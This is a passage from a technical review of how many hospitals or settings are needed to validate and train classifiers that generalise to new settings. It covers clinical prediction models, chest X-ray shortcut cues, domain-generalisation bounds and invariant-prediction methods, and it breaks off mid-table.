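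The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is still a poor measure of the damage. Within Mount Sinai the original network's AUROC was 0.805, and within NIH it was 0.733, so it did at least as well in Indiana as in either hospital it had trained on. The pooled figure was higher because it included comparisons between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, which the network could get right by recognising the hospital. A tester who calculates one score per setting avoids this mistake. (Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

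Testing at more hospitals doesn't reveal that a classifier relies on a cue they all share. One such cue is the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a tube and 0.770 on images without one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites this result and notes that another group found the same pattern in images from Stanford. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier that relies on such a cue may generalise well across hospitals and still be of little use for patients who have no tube yet.

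Researchers can sometimes find a cue that a model relies on without testing the model at a new hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. When its testers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Almost all of the network's apparent skill came from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them.

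### Chest X-ray classifiers since then

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, the average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, over the eight findings labelled in both places. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, over ten findings. They think it rose because the Hanoi labels were better. Radiologists had agreed on those labels, while software had extracted the NIH ones from written reports.

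The network's cut-offs, the output levels above which it flags a finding, transferred much worse. Chapagai and colleagues set them on NIH data, where the network caught 42% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it caught one of 121, although its AUROC for oedema there was still above 0.82. AUROC depends only on how the outputs are ranked, so it stays the same if every output drops by the same amount, but a fixed cut-off can then miss nearly every case.

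Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, report far lower scores. They trained seven network designs on each of four hospital datasets and tested each network on all four. The average AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.94 on data from the training hospital and between 0.48 and 0.90 on data from the others. Networks trained on NIH data and tested on Stanford data scored 0.48 to 0.54, about the same as guessing, while Chapagai and colleagues found 0.82 for the same pair. The two teams used different medical findings and different Stanford labels, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Image preparation may also have contributed, so these figures are weak evidence about X-ray classifiers in general.

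Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets mattered more than the network design, but one of their pairs is an exception. Seven designs trained in Boston had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 there and 0.49 to 0.86 on the Spanish dataset. Two classifiers trained on the same images can therefore score similarly in a familiar setting and very differently in a new one.

### An average that hides the spread

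Chest X-ray researchers usually have data from three or four hospitals, too few to estimate how much a model's score varies between hospitals. Riley and colleagues describe a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. For each study, they divided the number of cases the model expected by the number observed. The average ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.32), so on average the model's expected case count looks almost perfect.

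The 95% prediction interval for the ratio of predicted to observed cases in a new setting runs from 0.38 to 2.72, so the model might predict 38 cases for every 100 that occur in one place and 272 in another. The average ratio is close to 1 only because overprediction in some studies cancels underprediction in others. If the logarithm of the ratio varies as the interval assumes, fewer than four in ten new settings will have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

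The prediction interval for the model's AUROC is much narrower, 0.64 to 0.73. The model doesn't rank patients very well, but its ranking is about equally good at every hospital. A stable AUROC isn't enough to show that the model's performance transfers, because a doctor who withholds a scan when the predicted risk is 3% needs that figure to be right at their own hospital.

### How the choice of study decides the verdict

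In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) examined a model for patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) from a burst aneurysm. The model uses age, clinical condition, brain scans and a few other facts to predict whether a patient will have recovered reasonably well after at least three months. The researchers had data on 11,931 patients from 14 studies and treated each study as if it were the only test of the model.

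The model's AUROC (called the c-statistic in medical papers) averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. Researchers who tested it only on the 327 patients of a trial called IMASH would have found it about as good as random guessing, while those who tested it only on Columbia University's 1,500 patients would have called it excellent. Chance explains little of this difference, since the 95% intervals are 0.45 to 0.59 for IMASH and 0.82 to 0.86 for Columbia.

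With a pass mark of 0.70, the model passes in 11 of the 14 studies, so someone relying on a single study would have had about a four in five chance of approving it. The 14 results together justify much less confidence, because three failures in 14 random settings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to 47% of all settings.

De Winkel and colleagues give no prediction interval in their main results, but their 14 AUROCs are enough to calculate a rough one. Calculated on the logit scale with equal weight for each study, the interval runs from an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.87. It is probably a little too wide, because some studies had only 60 to 120 patients and their scores vary a good deal by chance.

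The table compares this with other clinical models. The COVID-19 model, which Van Calster and colleagues discuss, predicts death in hospital. Researchers tested it in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. QRISK2 is the cardiovascular model from the previous section.

| Model | Settings tested | 95% prediction interval for AUROC | 95% prediction interval for expected ÷ observed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein thrombosis | 12 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.38 to 2.72 |
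| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 14 | 0.55 to 0.87 | – |
| COVID-19 | 24 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.53 to 4.3 |
| QRISK2 | 364 | 0.76 to 0.88 | – |

### Testing a procedure instead of a model

De Winkel and colleagues got their 14 scores from internal-external cross-validation, the clinical name for leave-one-setting-out testing. De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*. Researchers fit the model to all the studies but one, then test it on the one left out. They repeat this for each study and combine the scores into an average and a prediction interval. If the results are good enough, they fit a final model to all the studies.

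With 14 studies, researchers test 14 models, each fitted to a different 13, but doctors would use a fifteenth, fitted to all 14, which nobody has tested. The scores measure how well the modelling procedure (the choice of predictors, the form of the equation and the method of fitting) works when researchers apply it to 13 studies and test the result on the remaining one. They are a reasonable guide to the final model if removing one study hardly changes the fit. In the haemorrhage data, one group of trials supplied 30% of the patients, so the model tested on those patients may have differed noticeably from the final one.

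The method uses all the data for both purposes, which helps when settings are scarce. One disadvantage, according to De Winkel and colleagues, is that the people who run it usually also built the model. These people can keep adjusting the procedure until the scores look good.

De Jong and colleagues built such adjustment into an algorithm that adds predictors one at a time according to the error in the left-out studies. Some versions also factor in how much that error varies. They tried it on the thrombosis patients, whom they counted as 11 studies. A model with three predictors had an average AUROC of 0.68. Every version of the algorithm added D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, along with other predictors, and the new models ranked patients better, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the errors in the overall level of risk varied between studies at least as much as before, so a hospital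 would still have had to correct the predicted risks for its own patients.

### Different patients or a different relation

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital even if the relationships it learned still hold there. Suppose it predicts heart disease mainly from age. It will separate patients well if their ages range from 30 to 80, but badly if they are all between 60 and 65, because their predicted risks will be nearly the same. Riley and colleagues cite a study of a coronary heart disease model in which the AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

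Researchers can separate this effect from a changed relation between the predictors and the outcome by calculating the AUROC that the model would have among the new patients if its predicted risks were correct. This calculation requires no outcome data. If the model-based AUROC is lower than the original AUROC, the new patients are harder to tell apart. If the observed AUROC is lower still, the relation has probably changed.

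The haemorrhage studies include both cases. The original AUROC was 0.77. In a large trial called ISAT, which had excluded 90% of the patients it screened, the model-based AUROC was 0.70 and the observed one 0.68, so the similarity among its patients explains most of the fall. In IMASH the model-based AUROC was 0.78 and the observed one 0.52. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the IMASH result to patient mix, but the model-based figure indicates that the patients were varied enough for the model to do well. Its predictions had almost no relation to their outcomes. IMASH had no records of the aneurysm's size or position, so the researchers had to estimate both. But missing data alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the model scored 0.76 in a Dutch registry that was missing even more.

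Both causes matter across many models. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, it was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. The new data came from clinical trials, which tend to select similar people, so that share may be smaller in ordinary hospitals.

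The relation between risk factors and clots differed across the thrombosis studies, so no single equation can be right in all of them. De Jong and colleagues fitted an equation with the same three predictors separately in each study. In one study, a patient with none of the three risk factors had a 4% chance of a clot, and a history of cancer multiplied the odds by 5.4. In another, the chance was 28%, and a history of cancer multiplied the odds by only 1.4.

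A difference in baseline risk is fairly easy to correct. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer model that researchers tested in eight countries. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme, had a 95% prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.58. The interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08 after the researchers re-estimated the baseline death rate in each country and left the rest of the model unchanged. A hospital can make this correction with a modest number of its own cases. It needs many more if the effects of the predictors differ, as the effect of cancer did in the thrombosis studies.

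### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

Medical papers often call a model "validated" after it has done well in one new hospital. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model can ever be called validated, because patients and measurement practices vary between places and over time. They give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over those years, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the growing overestimate.

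They also say that good scores in tens of varied places, with little spread, don't completely guarantee that a model will do well in the next one. That is correct, but it rules out only the claim that the model will do well in every setting. Claims about its average performance, or its performance in most settings, can still hold as long as the hospitals stay roughly as they were.

Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to build fewer new models, test the promising ones in more places, measure how much performance varies, and keep checking a model after a hospital adopts it. They also recommend a local test before adoption. Any such test needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group, according to the rules of thumb they cite.

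Reporting guidelines have moved in the same direction. TRIPOD-Cluster is a 19-item checklist for studies with patients from several hospitals, practices or earlier studies. In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers should report how performance varies between these groups as well as the overall result. They too call "validation" a misleading term, because it suggests a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. In earlier proposals for such a checklist, Riley and colleagues specifically asked for 95% prediction intervals for performance in a new setting.

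### How many hospitals researchers usually have

Multi-hospital data are now common. Barreñada and colleagues cite a registry of clinical models in which 64% of those developed after 2000 used data from more than one centre. But the number of settings is usually small. Riley and colleagues say that researchers who pool patient records from earlier studies typically have fewer than ten. Some collections are larger, such as one on head injuries with 15 studies and one on cancer and nutrition with 23 centres.

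These numbers of settings are often enough to estimate a model's average performance, but not to support a claim about most hospitals. The haemorrhage model's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.08 across studies, so 13 settings give the average a 95% margin of error of 0.05, and de Winkel and colleagues had 14. But if a model passes in all nine settings tested, it could still fail in up to 28% of hospitals, at 95% confidence. With 23 settings the figure is 12%, and reaching 5% takes 59. De Jong and colleagues add that no available method can reliably estimate the spread between settings from fewer than ten of them, so the prediction interval is itself uncertain when researchers most need it.

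Riley and colleagues suggest that researchers with hundreds of settings hold back at least 20 for testing, just above the 19 needed for a 95% forecast about one new hospital. The count of 19 assumes a random draw, but they advise choosing the 20 deliberately to cover a wide range of populations. A deliberate choice is more likely to include an unusual hospital, but the tester can't then use the number of failures to estimate the failure rate across all hospitals.

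Most collections with well over 59 settings come from general practice, and hospital researchers rarely have anything comparable. One British database covers 674 practices. In 2016 a licence for it cost £255,000 a year, or about half that for universities.

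## How many settings it takes when the classifier was chosen or trained on them

The rule that 59 passes limit the failing share to 5% assumes that developers finished the classifier before anyone looked at the 59 settings. Suppose developers build thirty versions of a diagnostic model, each of which fails in a fifth of all hospitals, and try them all at the same ten hospitals. Any one version passes at all ten with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. If the versions fail in unrelated places, the chance that at least one of the thirty passes at all ten is 97%. The developers will pick that version, although it is no better than the others.

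Choosing a classifier by its average score also inflates that score. If accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 points, an average over ten hospitals has a standard error of 1.9 points. The best of thirty equally good versions will look about 4 points better than it is, if their errors are unrelated.

### Choosing from a finite list

The usual correction relies on the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Take a list of m classifiers that developers fixed before seeing any results. Each classifier that fails in more than a share γ of settings passes k random tests with probability below (1 − γ)^k, and the list contains at most m of these. The chance that any bad classifier passes all k tests is therefore at most

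m(1 − γ)^k.

Setting this equal to the tolerated risk δ, here 5%, gives the number of settings needed.

| Classifiers on the list | Settings needed for γ = 10% | Settings needed for γ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 59 |
| 10 | 51 | 104 |
| 100 | 73 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 194 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 328 |

At γ = 5%, a list of classifiers ten times as long needs only about 45 more settings, because each added setting makes every bad classifier less likely to pass.

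The bound is often pessimistic because it adds up the chances of passing as if two bad classifiers never passed together, but versions of the same model tend to fail in the same settings. In the toy model from the first section, a classifier follows a spurious cue in a share s of cases, and s can take infinitely many values. With a pass mark of 70% accuracy, a classifier fails in every setting where one with a lower s fails. The chance that any bad classifier passes is therefore no larger than the chance for a single bad one, so 59 settings are enough for all of them.

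Developers rarely know the right value of m, which counts every version they could have picked, including those they didn't write about. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a hidden choice of this kind in DomainBed, a popular benchmark for testing classifiers in new settings. Researchers may have used knowledge of the test data to set the range of training options to search, and the benchmark lets a method use different options for each test setting.

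Revising a classifier after each test makes m even larger. If developers learn only that a version failed somewhere, and stop at the first one that passes everywhere, m is the number of versions. If they also learn how many settings each version failed, their next version can depend on that number, so m has to count every version they might have built. For ten versions and γ = 5%, the union bound requires 104 settings in the first case and about 1,320 in the second. The second figure is for the worst case, and ordinary revision probably overfits to the test settings far less.

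The simplest remedy is to keep 59 settings that nobody looks at until the choice is final. A company with 149 settings could use all of them to choose among 100 versions, or use 90 to choose and then test the winner on the other 59. Both give the same guarantee if the winner passes everywhere, but the second doesn't require knowing m, the number of versions compared. However, the 59 settings can be used for only one attempt.

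Holding out settings also helps in choosing the classifier. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend leave-one-setting-out testing for deciding how tightly to restrict a model during training. They point out that scores on new cases from familiar settings are too optimistic, whereas scores on held-out settings are unbiased. Held-out scores are unbiased for each candidate on its own, but the winner's score is still biased upward because it was picked for being the highest.

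### From lists to patterns of failure

Training chooses a classifier from a list of possible ones. A classifier that fits in a one-megabyte file is one of 2^8,000,000 possible files, so the union bound at γ = 5% would require about 108 million settings. But most of these files behave like many others, so a better count would ignore differences that don't affect where a classifier succeeds and fails.

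Learning theory has a measure of this kind for single cases, the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of cases if, for every way of giving each case one of two labels, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, the class of rules that flag a patient whose blood value is above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can flag or clear any one patient, but given two patients with different values, they can't flag the one with the lower value and clear the other.

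Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, define a similar measure for whole settings. Choose an error limit L and a gap g. A class of classifiers shatters a set S of settings if, for every subset E of S, it contains a classifier h with

- error(h) < L − g in every setting in E, and
- error(h) > L in every other setting in S.

The domain shattering dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of settings that the class shatters. A small example has four classifiers and two hospitals, with L equal to 30% and g equal to 5 points.

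| Classifier | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |

The four classifiers show every combination of success and failure, so they shatter the two hospitals and d is 2. A developer who picks a classifier for its low error at A cannot tell from that how it will do at B. If the list contained only classifiers 1 and 4, d would be 1, and a test at either hospital would show how the classifier does at both.

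### Training for the worst setting

Dwork and colleagues analyse a training method that picks, from a class of classifiers, the one whose largest estimated error across the k observed settings is smallest. For every estimate to be within ε of the true error, each setting must supply on the order of (V + log(k/δ))/ε² cases, where V is the VC dimension of the class.

The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class has an error of at most L − g − 2ε in every setting. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new settings in which the chosen classifier's error exceeds L is at most a constant times

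(d log² k + log(1/δ)) / k.

This is a most-settings claim about a classifier trained on the same settings that are used to support the claim. Its only assumption about how the settings are related is that they are random draws. But a class may contain no classifier that is tolerable in every setting. The thrombosis patients in the previous section could be an example, since the effect of a risk factor differed from study to study.

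Ordinary training pools the cases from all settings and minimises the overall error, so it can pick a different classifier from training that minimises the error in the worst setting. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two classifiers. One has an error of 0.3 in every setting. The other has an error of 0 in half the settings and 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its pooled error is 0.25, even though it is no better than guessing in half the settings. Training for the worst setting picks the first if the data include at least one setting where the second has an error of 0.5.

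The same thing happens in the toy population where one setting in ten reverses the cue. Overall, the cue agrees with the label 84% of the time and the stable feature does 80% of the time, so pooled training on many settings picks the classifier that always follows the cue. That classifier is 10% accurate in settings where the cue reverses. Worst-setting training also picks it until the training settings include a reversed one, and then picks the stable classifier.

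Training for the worst setting also has disadvantages. It lowers average accuracy by about four points in this example. And a single hospital with badly recorded labels can determine which classifier is chosen, because almost any classifier will have its largest error there.

### Treating a whole setting as one data point

The proof of the upper bound turns each classifier into a rule that labels a setting "fail" if the classifier's error there is above L and "pass" if it is below L − g, and leaves it unlabeled otherwise. By definition, the VC dimension of these rules is d. The chosen classifier passes in all k observed settings because the tolerable classifier does and the estimates are accurate enough. The proof then bounds the chance that some classifier passes in all k observed settings but fails in more than a share γ of the population.

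Dwork and colleagues imagine drawing a second random batch of k settings. A classifier that fails in more than a fraction γ of the population has at least an even chance of failing in more than γk/2 settings in the second batch. They then pool the 2k settings and split them at random into two new batches of k. For any one pattern of passes and failures with more than γk/2 failures, the chance that every failure lands in the second batch is at most (1 − γ/4)^k.

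The union bound works as it did for the finite list, except that it sums over patterns instead of classifiers. A class with dimension d produces at most (2k)^(c·d·log 2k) patterns on 2k settings, for some constant c, and the logarithm of that number gives the d log² k term. The extra logarithm comes from the settings without a label. If every setting had a definite label, the number of patterns would grow roughly as k^d and the term would be d log k.

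A lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/k shows that the dependence on d is real, but the bound can't hold for every family of settings. If each setting has inputs that occur nowhere else, and developers know the family in advance, they can use the best answer for each setting without training on any, however large d is.

Dwork and colleagues rule this out by extending the family slightly. They take d settings that the class shatters and add a twin for each, along with one easy setting in which every classifier in the class is always right. A twin mixes cases from the easy setting with cases from the original whose labels they have flipped, so a classifier that does well in the original does badly in the twin. In the population they construct, most draws give the easy setting, and a share 4γ is spread over d rare settings. A coin toss decides whether each rare setting is the original or its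 twin. A learner who has not met a rare setting can only guess which version it is, and the proof shows that at least d/(16γ) draws are needed to meet enough of them. (The error limit in this result is slightly stricter than L. With L at 30% and g at 5 points, it is about 26%.)

### Simple classifiers and similar settings

The dimension d can't be much larger than the VC dimension V. Dwork and colleagues prove that d is at most of order V log(1/g), and that some classes reach this order. So if developers can learn a class from enough cases in one setting, they can also learn it across settings, provided it contains a tolerable classifier.

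Cut-off rules on a single number show how d can exceed V. Their VC dimension is 1, but suppose that in one setting the correct label alternates from one value to the next. Moving the cut-off up by one step takes the error from just under 30% to just over, and the next step takes it back. Other settings can alternate at other places, so different cut-offs can produce many patterns of success and failure. These patterns depend on tiny differences in error, so a larger gap g removes them.

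Conversely, d can be tiny even for a very complex class. If every classifier's error differs by at most g between any two settings, no classifier can have an error below L − g in one and above L in another. The class then can't shatter any two settings, so d is at most 1. One training setting is enough, because a classifier with an error below L − g there stays within L everywhere. More generally, if the settings form c groups, and every classifier's error in a setting is within g/2 of its error at the group's centre, d is at most c.

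However, a dimension of 1 doesn't imply that settings are similar. The toy population also has a dimension of 1 for the limits used above, yet its reversed settings are as different as possible from the ordinary ones. Developers still need to draw 29 settings to be reasonably sure of including a reversed one. The dimension measures how much harder it is to train a classifier than to test a finished one, and testing alone can require many settings.

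### How fast the average error falls

Other theorems concern the average claim. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, give a lower bound on excess error, which is a classifier's average error over all settings minus that of the best possible classifier. All settings in their model share the same r distinct inputs, but they can disagree about the labels. For each input, a random setting gives the more common label with probability at least (1 + h)/2, where h is between 0 and 1. The best classifier belongs to a class with VC dimension V, and r ≤ V ≤ k. The theorem states that, even with unlimited cases from each setting, every learning method has some population on which its expected excess error is at least

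c × min( (r − 1)/(kh), √((r − 1)/k) ),

where c is a positive constant.

For each input, a setting can be thought of as one toss of a biased coin. More cases from the same setting make it clearer how that toss landed, but finding out which way the coin is biased requires more settings.

But the proof doesn't establish the theorem as stated. The theorem allows unlimited labelled cases per setting, while the step that measures how much can be learned from each setting counts only one. When h = 1, every setting gives the same labels, so one setting with unlimited cases is enough to learn them all and the excess error is zero, but the formula gives a positive number.

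The coin argument does support a weaker bound. Suppose each of 100 settings gives the more common label for an input with probability 55%. A majority vote over the settings picks the wrong label about 16% of the time, and each mistake lowers accuracy on that input by 10 points, so the average excess error is about 1.6 points. With 25 settings and a probability of 60%, the average excess error is about 3.1 points. This unavoidable error falls as 1/√k for k settings, so halving it takes four times as many settings, however many cases each one has.

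Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, find the same rate when the mix of inputs varies between settings but the relation between inputs and label stays fixed. For typical classes of classifiers, pooled training on k settings with n cases each gives an average error within order 1/√(kn) + 1/√k of the best classifier's. They also prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. Pooled training is therefore hard to beat for the average claim, at least when the relation is fixed, but it can be a poor choice for the most-settings claim.

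### Do too few settings explain weak benchmark results?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, used DomainBed to compare pooled training with methods designed for new settings, and none of these methods reliably beat pooled training. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the number of training settings. None of DomainBed's seven datasets has more than six settings, and the coloured digits described in the first section have two for training.

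Their theorem only weakly supports this explanation. The appendix proves it with c = 1/54, and r − 1 is smaller than k, so the bound is always below 1.9 percentage points. But on the coloured digits, accuracy under ordinary training fell by about 70 points in the new setting. The theorem also concerns the average over the population the training settings came from, whereas the designers of that test chose a setting that reverses the colour cue.

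The experiment in the same paper is more informative. Wang and colleagues used nine methods to train classifiers on coloured digits from up to 192 settings. They drew the strength of the colour cue at random for each setting, from always wrong to always right, and tested in a setting where colour was useless. The table gives accuracy for three of the methods. GroupDRO is a practical form of worst-setting training, and invariant risk minimisation is the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which is meant to make a classifier rely only on stable features.

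| Training settings | Pooled training | GroupDRO | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time, and pooled training gets most of the way to that ceiling with ten settings. The random colour cues cancel out over many settings, so colour agrees with the label only about half the time and doesn't help predict it. This would also explain why GroupDRO has no advantage here. Each new setting also added about 7,000 images by default, so part of the gain may come from extra data.

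The experiment shows that more settings help when they are drawn at random from a varied population. It doesn't show that the specialised methods are limited by a shortage of settings, since pooled training also improved with more settings and stayed ahead of invariant risk minimisation throughout. Li and colleagues argue instead that the methods differ mainly in how tightly they restrict the model, so a well-restricted model with pooled training does about as well as the specialised methods.

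The range of training settings also seems to matter for a much larger model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on web pictures of only one kind, either natural photographs or renditions such as drawings. Their performance on other kinds of picture fell to roughly that of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller photo collection. Much of the original CLIP's success in new settings therefore seems to come from having similar pictures in its training data.

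### What the bounds leave out

These results describe how the required number of settings grows, but most omit the constants needed to calculate it. For d = 10 and γ = δ = 5%, the lower bound of Dwork and colleagues is 13 settings, and their upper bound would be about 19,600 if its unstated constant were 1. Theorists regard two such bounds as nearly matching because they differ only by logarithmic factors, but a hospital network could have 13 settings and still fall short of 19,600.

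The values of d are also unknown. Dwork and colleagues note that their dimension, like the VC dimension, is generally difficult to compute, so developers can't look up its value for a neural network and calculate how many hospitals they need.

Bounds with explicit constants tend to require too many settings to be practical. Li and colleagues bound the average error of any classifier in a class by its training error plus several other terms, one of which depends only on the number of settings and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, that term falls to 5 points only with about 7,900 settings, before any allowance for the complexity of the class. A finished classifier whose accuracy varies by 6 points between settings needs testing in only nine settings for the same margin. Much of the difference arises because the bound must hold for every classifier in the class and for any spread between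 settings. Developers who want a usable number will usually do better to test the trained classifier on settings that weren't used to choose or train it.

The bounds may also be missing structure. Zheng (*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, 2026) notes that earlier theorems assume enough cases in each setting, and derives a required number per setting that falls as settings are added, but never below a fixed minimum. That minimum comes from an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that fewer cases would fail. Wang, Bai and colleagues (*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, 2026) object that existing theory treats settings as points with no distances between them. Their bound includes the settings' distances from a common reference distribution.

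The most serious limitation of these guarantees is that they all assume the training settings are drawn at random from the deployment population. When they are not, training to minimise error in the worst setting offers no protection. In the original coloured-digit test, a classifier that uses only colour has an error of 20% in its worst training setting, against 25% for one that uses only shape. The method therefore selects the colour classifier, which is right only 10% of the time in the new setting, where the link between colour and label reverses.

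## How many settings separate stable features from spurious ones

The two training settings in the coloured-digit test contain evidence against relying on colour, because colour agrees with the label more often in one setting than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. A training method that looks for relations that stay the same across settings could discard colour, even though this lowers the score in every setting the developers have.

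A method that separates stable features from spurious ones aims to support a claim about every setting. It needs enough training settings that only the stable features look stable across all of them. Most theorems on the subject assume unlimited cases in each setting, so any remaining mistake comes from having too few settings. These theorems cover only training, so the classifier still needs a test in new settings.

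### Testing which relations stay the same

The idea comes from causal inference. Suppose smoking and age directly affect the risk of a lung disease, and the disease causes a cough. Hospitals differ in their patients' ages and smoking rates, but a 60-year-old smoker has the same risk at each hospital if no other cause differs between hospitals. A cough is a less dependable predictor because it is weaker evidence of the disease where colds are common.

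Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a method for data with a list of measured variables. Invariant causal prediction works as follows:

1. List every subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit an equation that predicts the target, and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all settings. Reject the subset if they differ.
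3. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, one gene's activity varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes, so the method rejects the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant after a certain second gene's activity was added to the equation, so the method keeps the subset containing only that second gene.

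If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the final list contains no false causes with probability at least 95%. The full set of true causes survives with at least that probability, and when it does, step 3 can report only its members. But the method is conservative, and it reports nothing if two surviving subsets have no variable in common.

One setting is never enough, because without another to compare it with, the empty subset can't be ruled out. With unlimited data, adding a setting can rule out more subsets but can't restore any, so the list of identified causes never gets shorter.

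Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear relations with normally distributed noise, the method finds every cause if it has one ordinary setting and, for each variable, one setting in which an experimenter changed only that variable. With 20 variables, that makes 21 settings. Two settings can be enough if the second changes the noise in every variable except the target, by random amounts. Two can also be enough if the second changes a single cause, provided that all the other causes affect this one directly, it affects none of them, and no effects cancel by coincidence.

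Even with more settings, the method can miss causes because of a coincidence. In one example, the target is the sum of two causes and some noise, and the second cause tends to offset the first. An experimenter fixes the first cause at zero in one new setting and the second cause at zero in another. The target then has the same distribution in both new settings as in the original, so the method can't reject the empty subset and finds no causes. Fixing each cause at a value other than its average would have avoided this.

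Two settings can make the wrong set of features look stable, and a third can correct the error. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples with two features. In one, the first feature looks stable in two settings, both alone and together with the second, and a third setting rules out the pair. In another, the first feature alone looks stable in two settings, but a third shows that only the pair is stable. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) notes that even one setting may be enough if developers already know enough about the form of the stable relation.

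The count also depends on how developers group their data. Merging small hospitals gives more cases per setting, which makes each test more sensitive, but even with unlimited data, it can't reveal more causes and may reveal fewer. Developers can also split one dataset into several settings. A random split is useless because both halves have the same distribution. They can split by something the target can't affect, such as the patient's year of birth, but not by a consequence of the target. If developers divided X-ray patients by whether they had a chest tube, almost everyone with a tube would have a collapsed lung whatever their risk factors, and the true causes would look unstable.

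### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction has to consider every subset of the variables, which means about a million subsets for 20 variables. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) treats this search as a separate problem because it can be hard even when unlimited data from a few settings determine the answer. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, and a single pixel doesn't cause an animal to be a cow.

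Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for data like images. It learns a representation Φ, which turns each input into a few numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. If R_e is the error in setting e, IRM solves this problem:

minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training settings, subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them.

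A pair that meets the condition is an invariant predictor for those settings. In the coloured-digit test, a representation that includes colour fails the condition because the best classifier relies more on colour in the setting where colour is more reliable.

The condition is hard to enforce, since checking any Φ means solving a separate training problem in each setting. The practical version uses a penalty:

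minimise the sum over settings of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)².

Here Φ outputs the prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. If the slope is not zero, scaling the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in that setting, so Φ is not optimal there. The factor λ sets how strongly training penalizes a nonzero slope, and with λ at zero, the method is ordinary pooled training.

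An example from the same paper shows what the penalty does. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. X₁ has variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. In one training setting σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best linear predictions of Y are:

| Variables used | Setting with σ² = 10 | Setting with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
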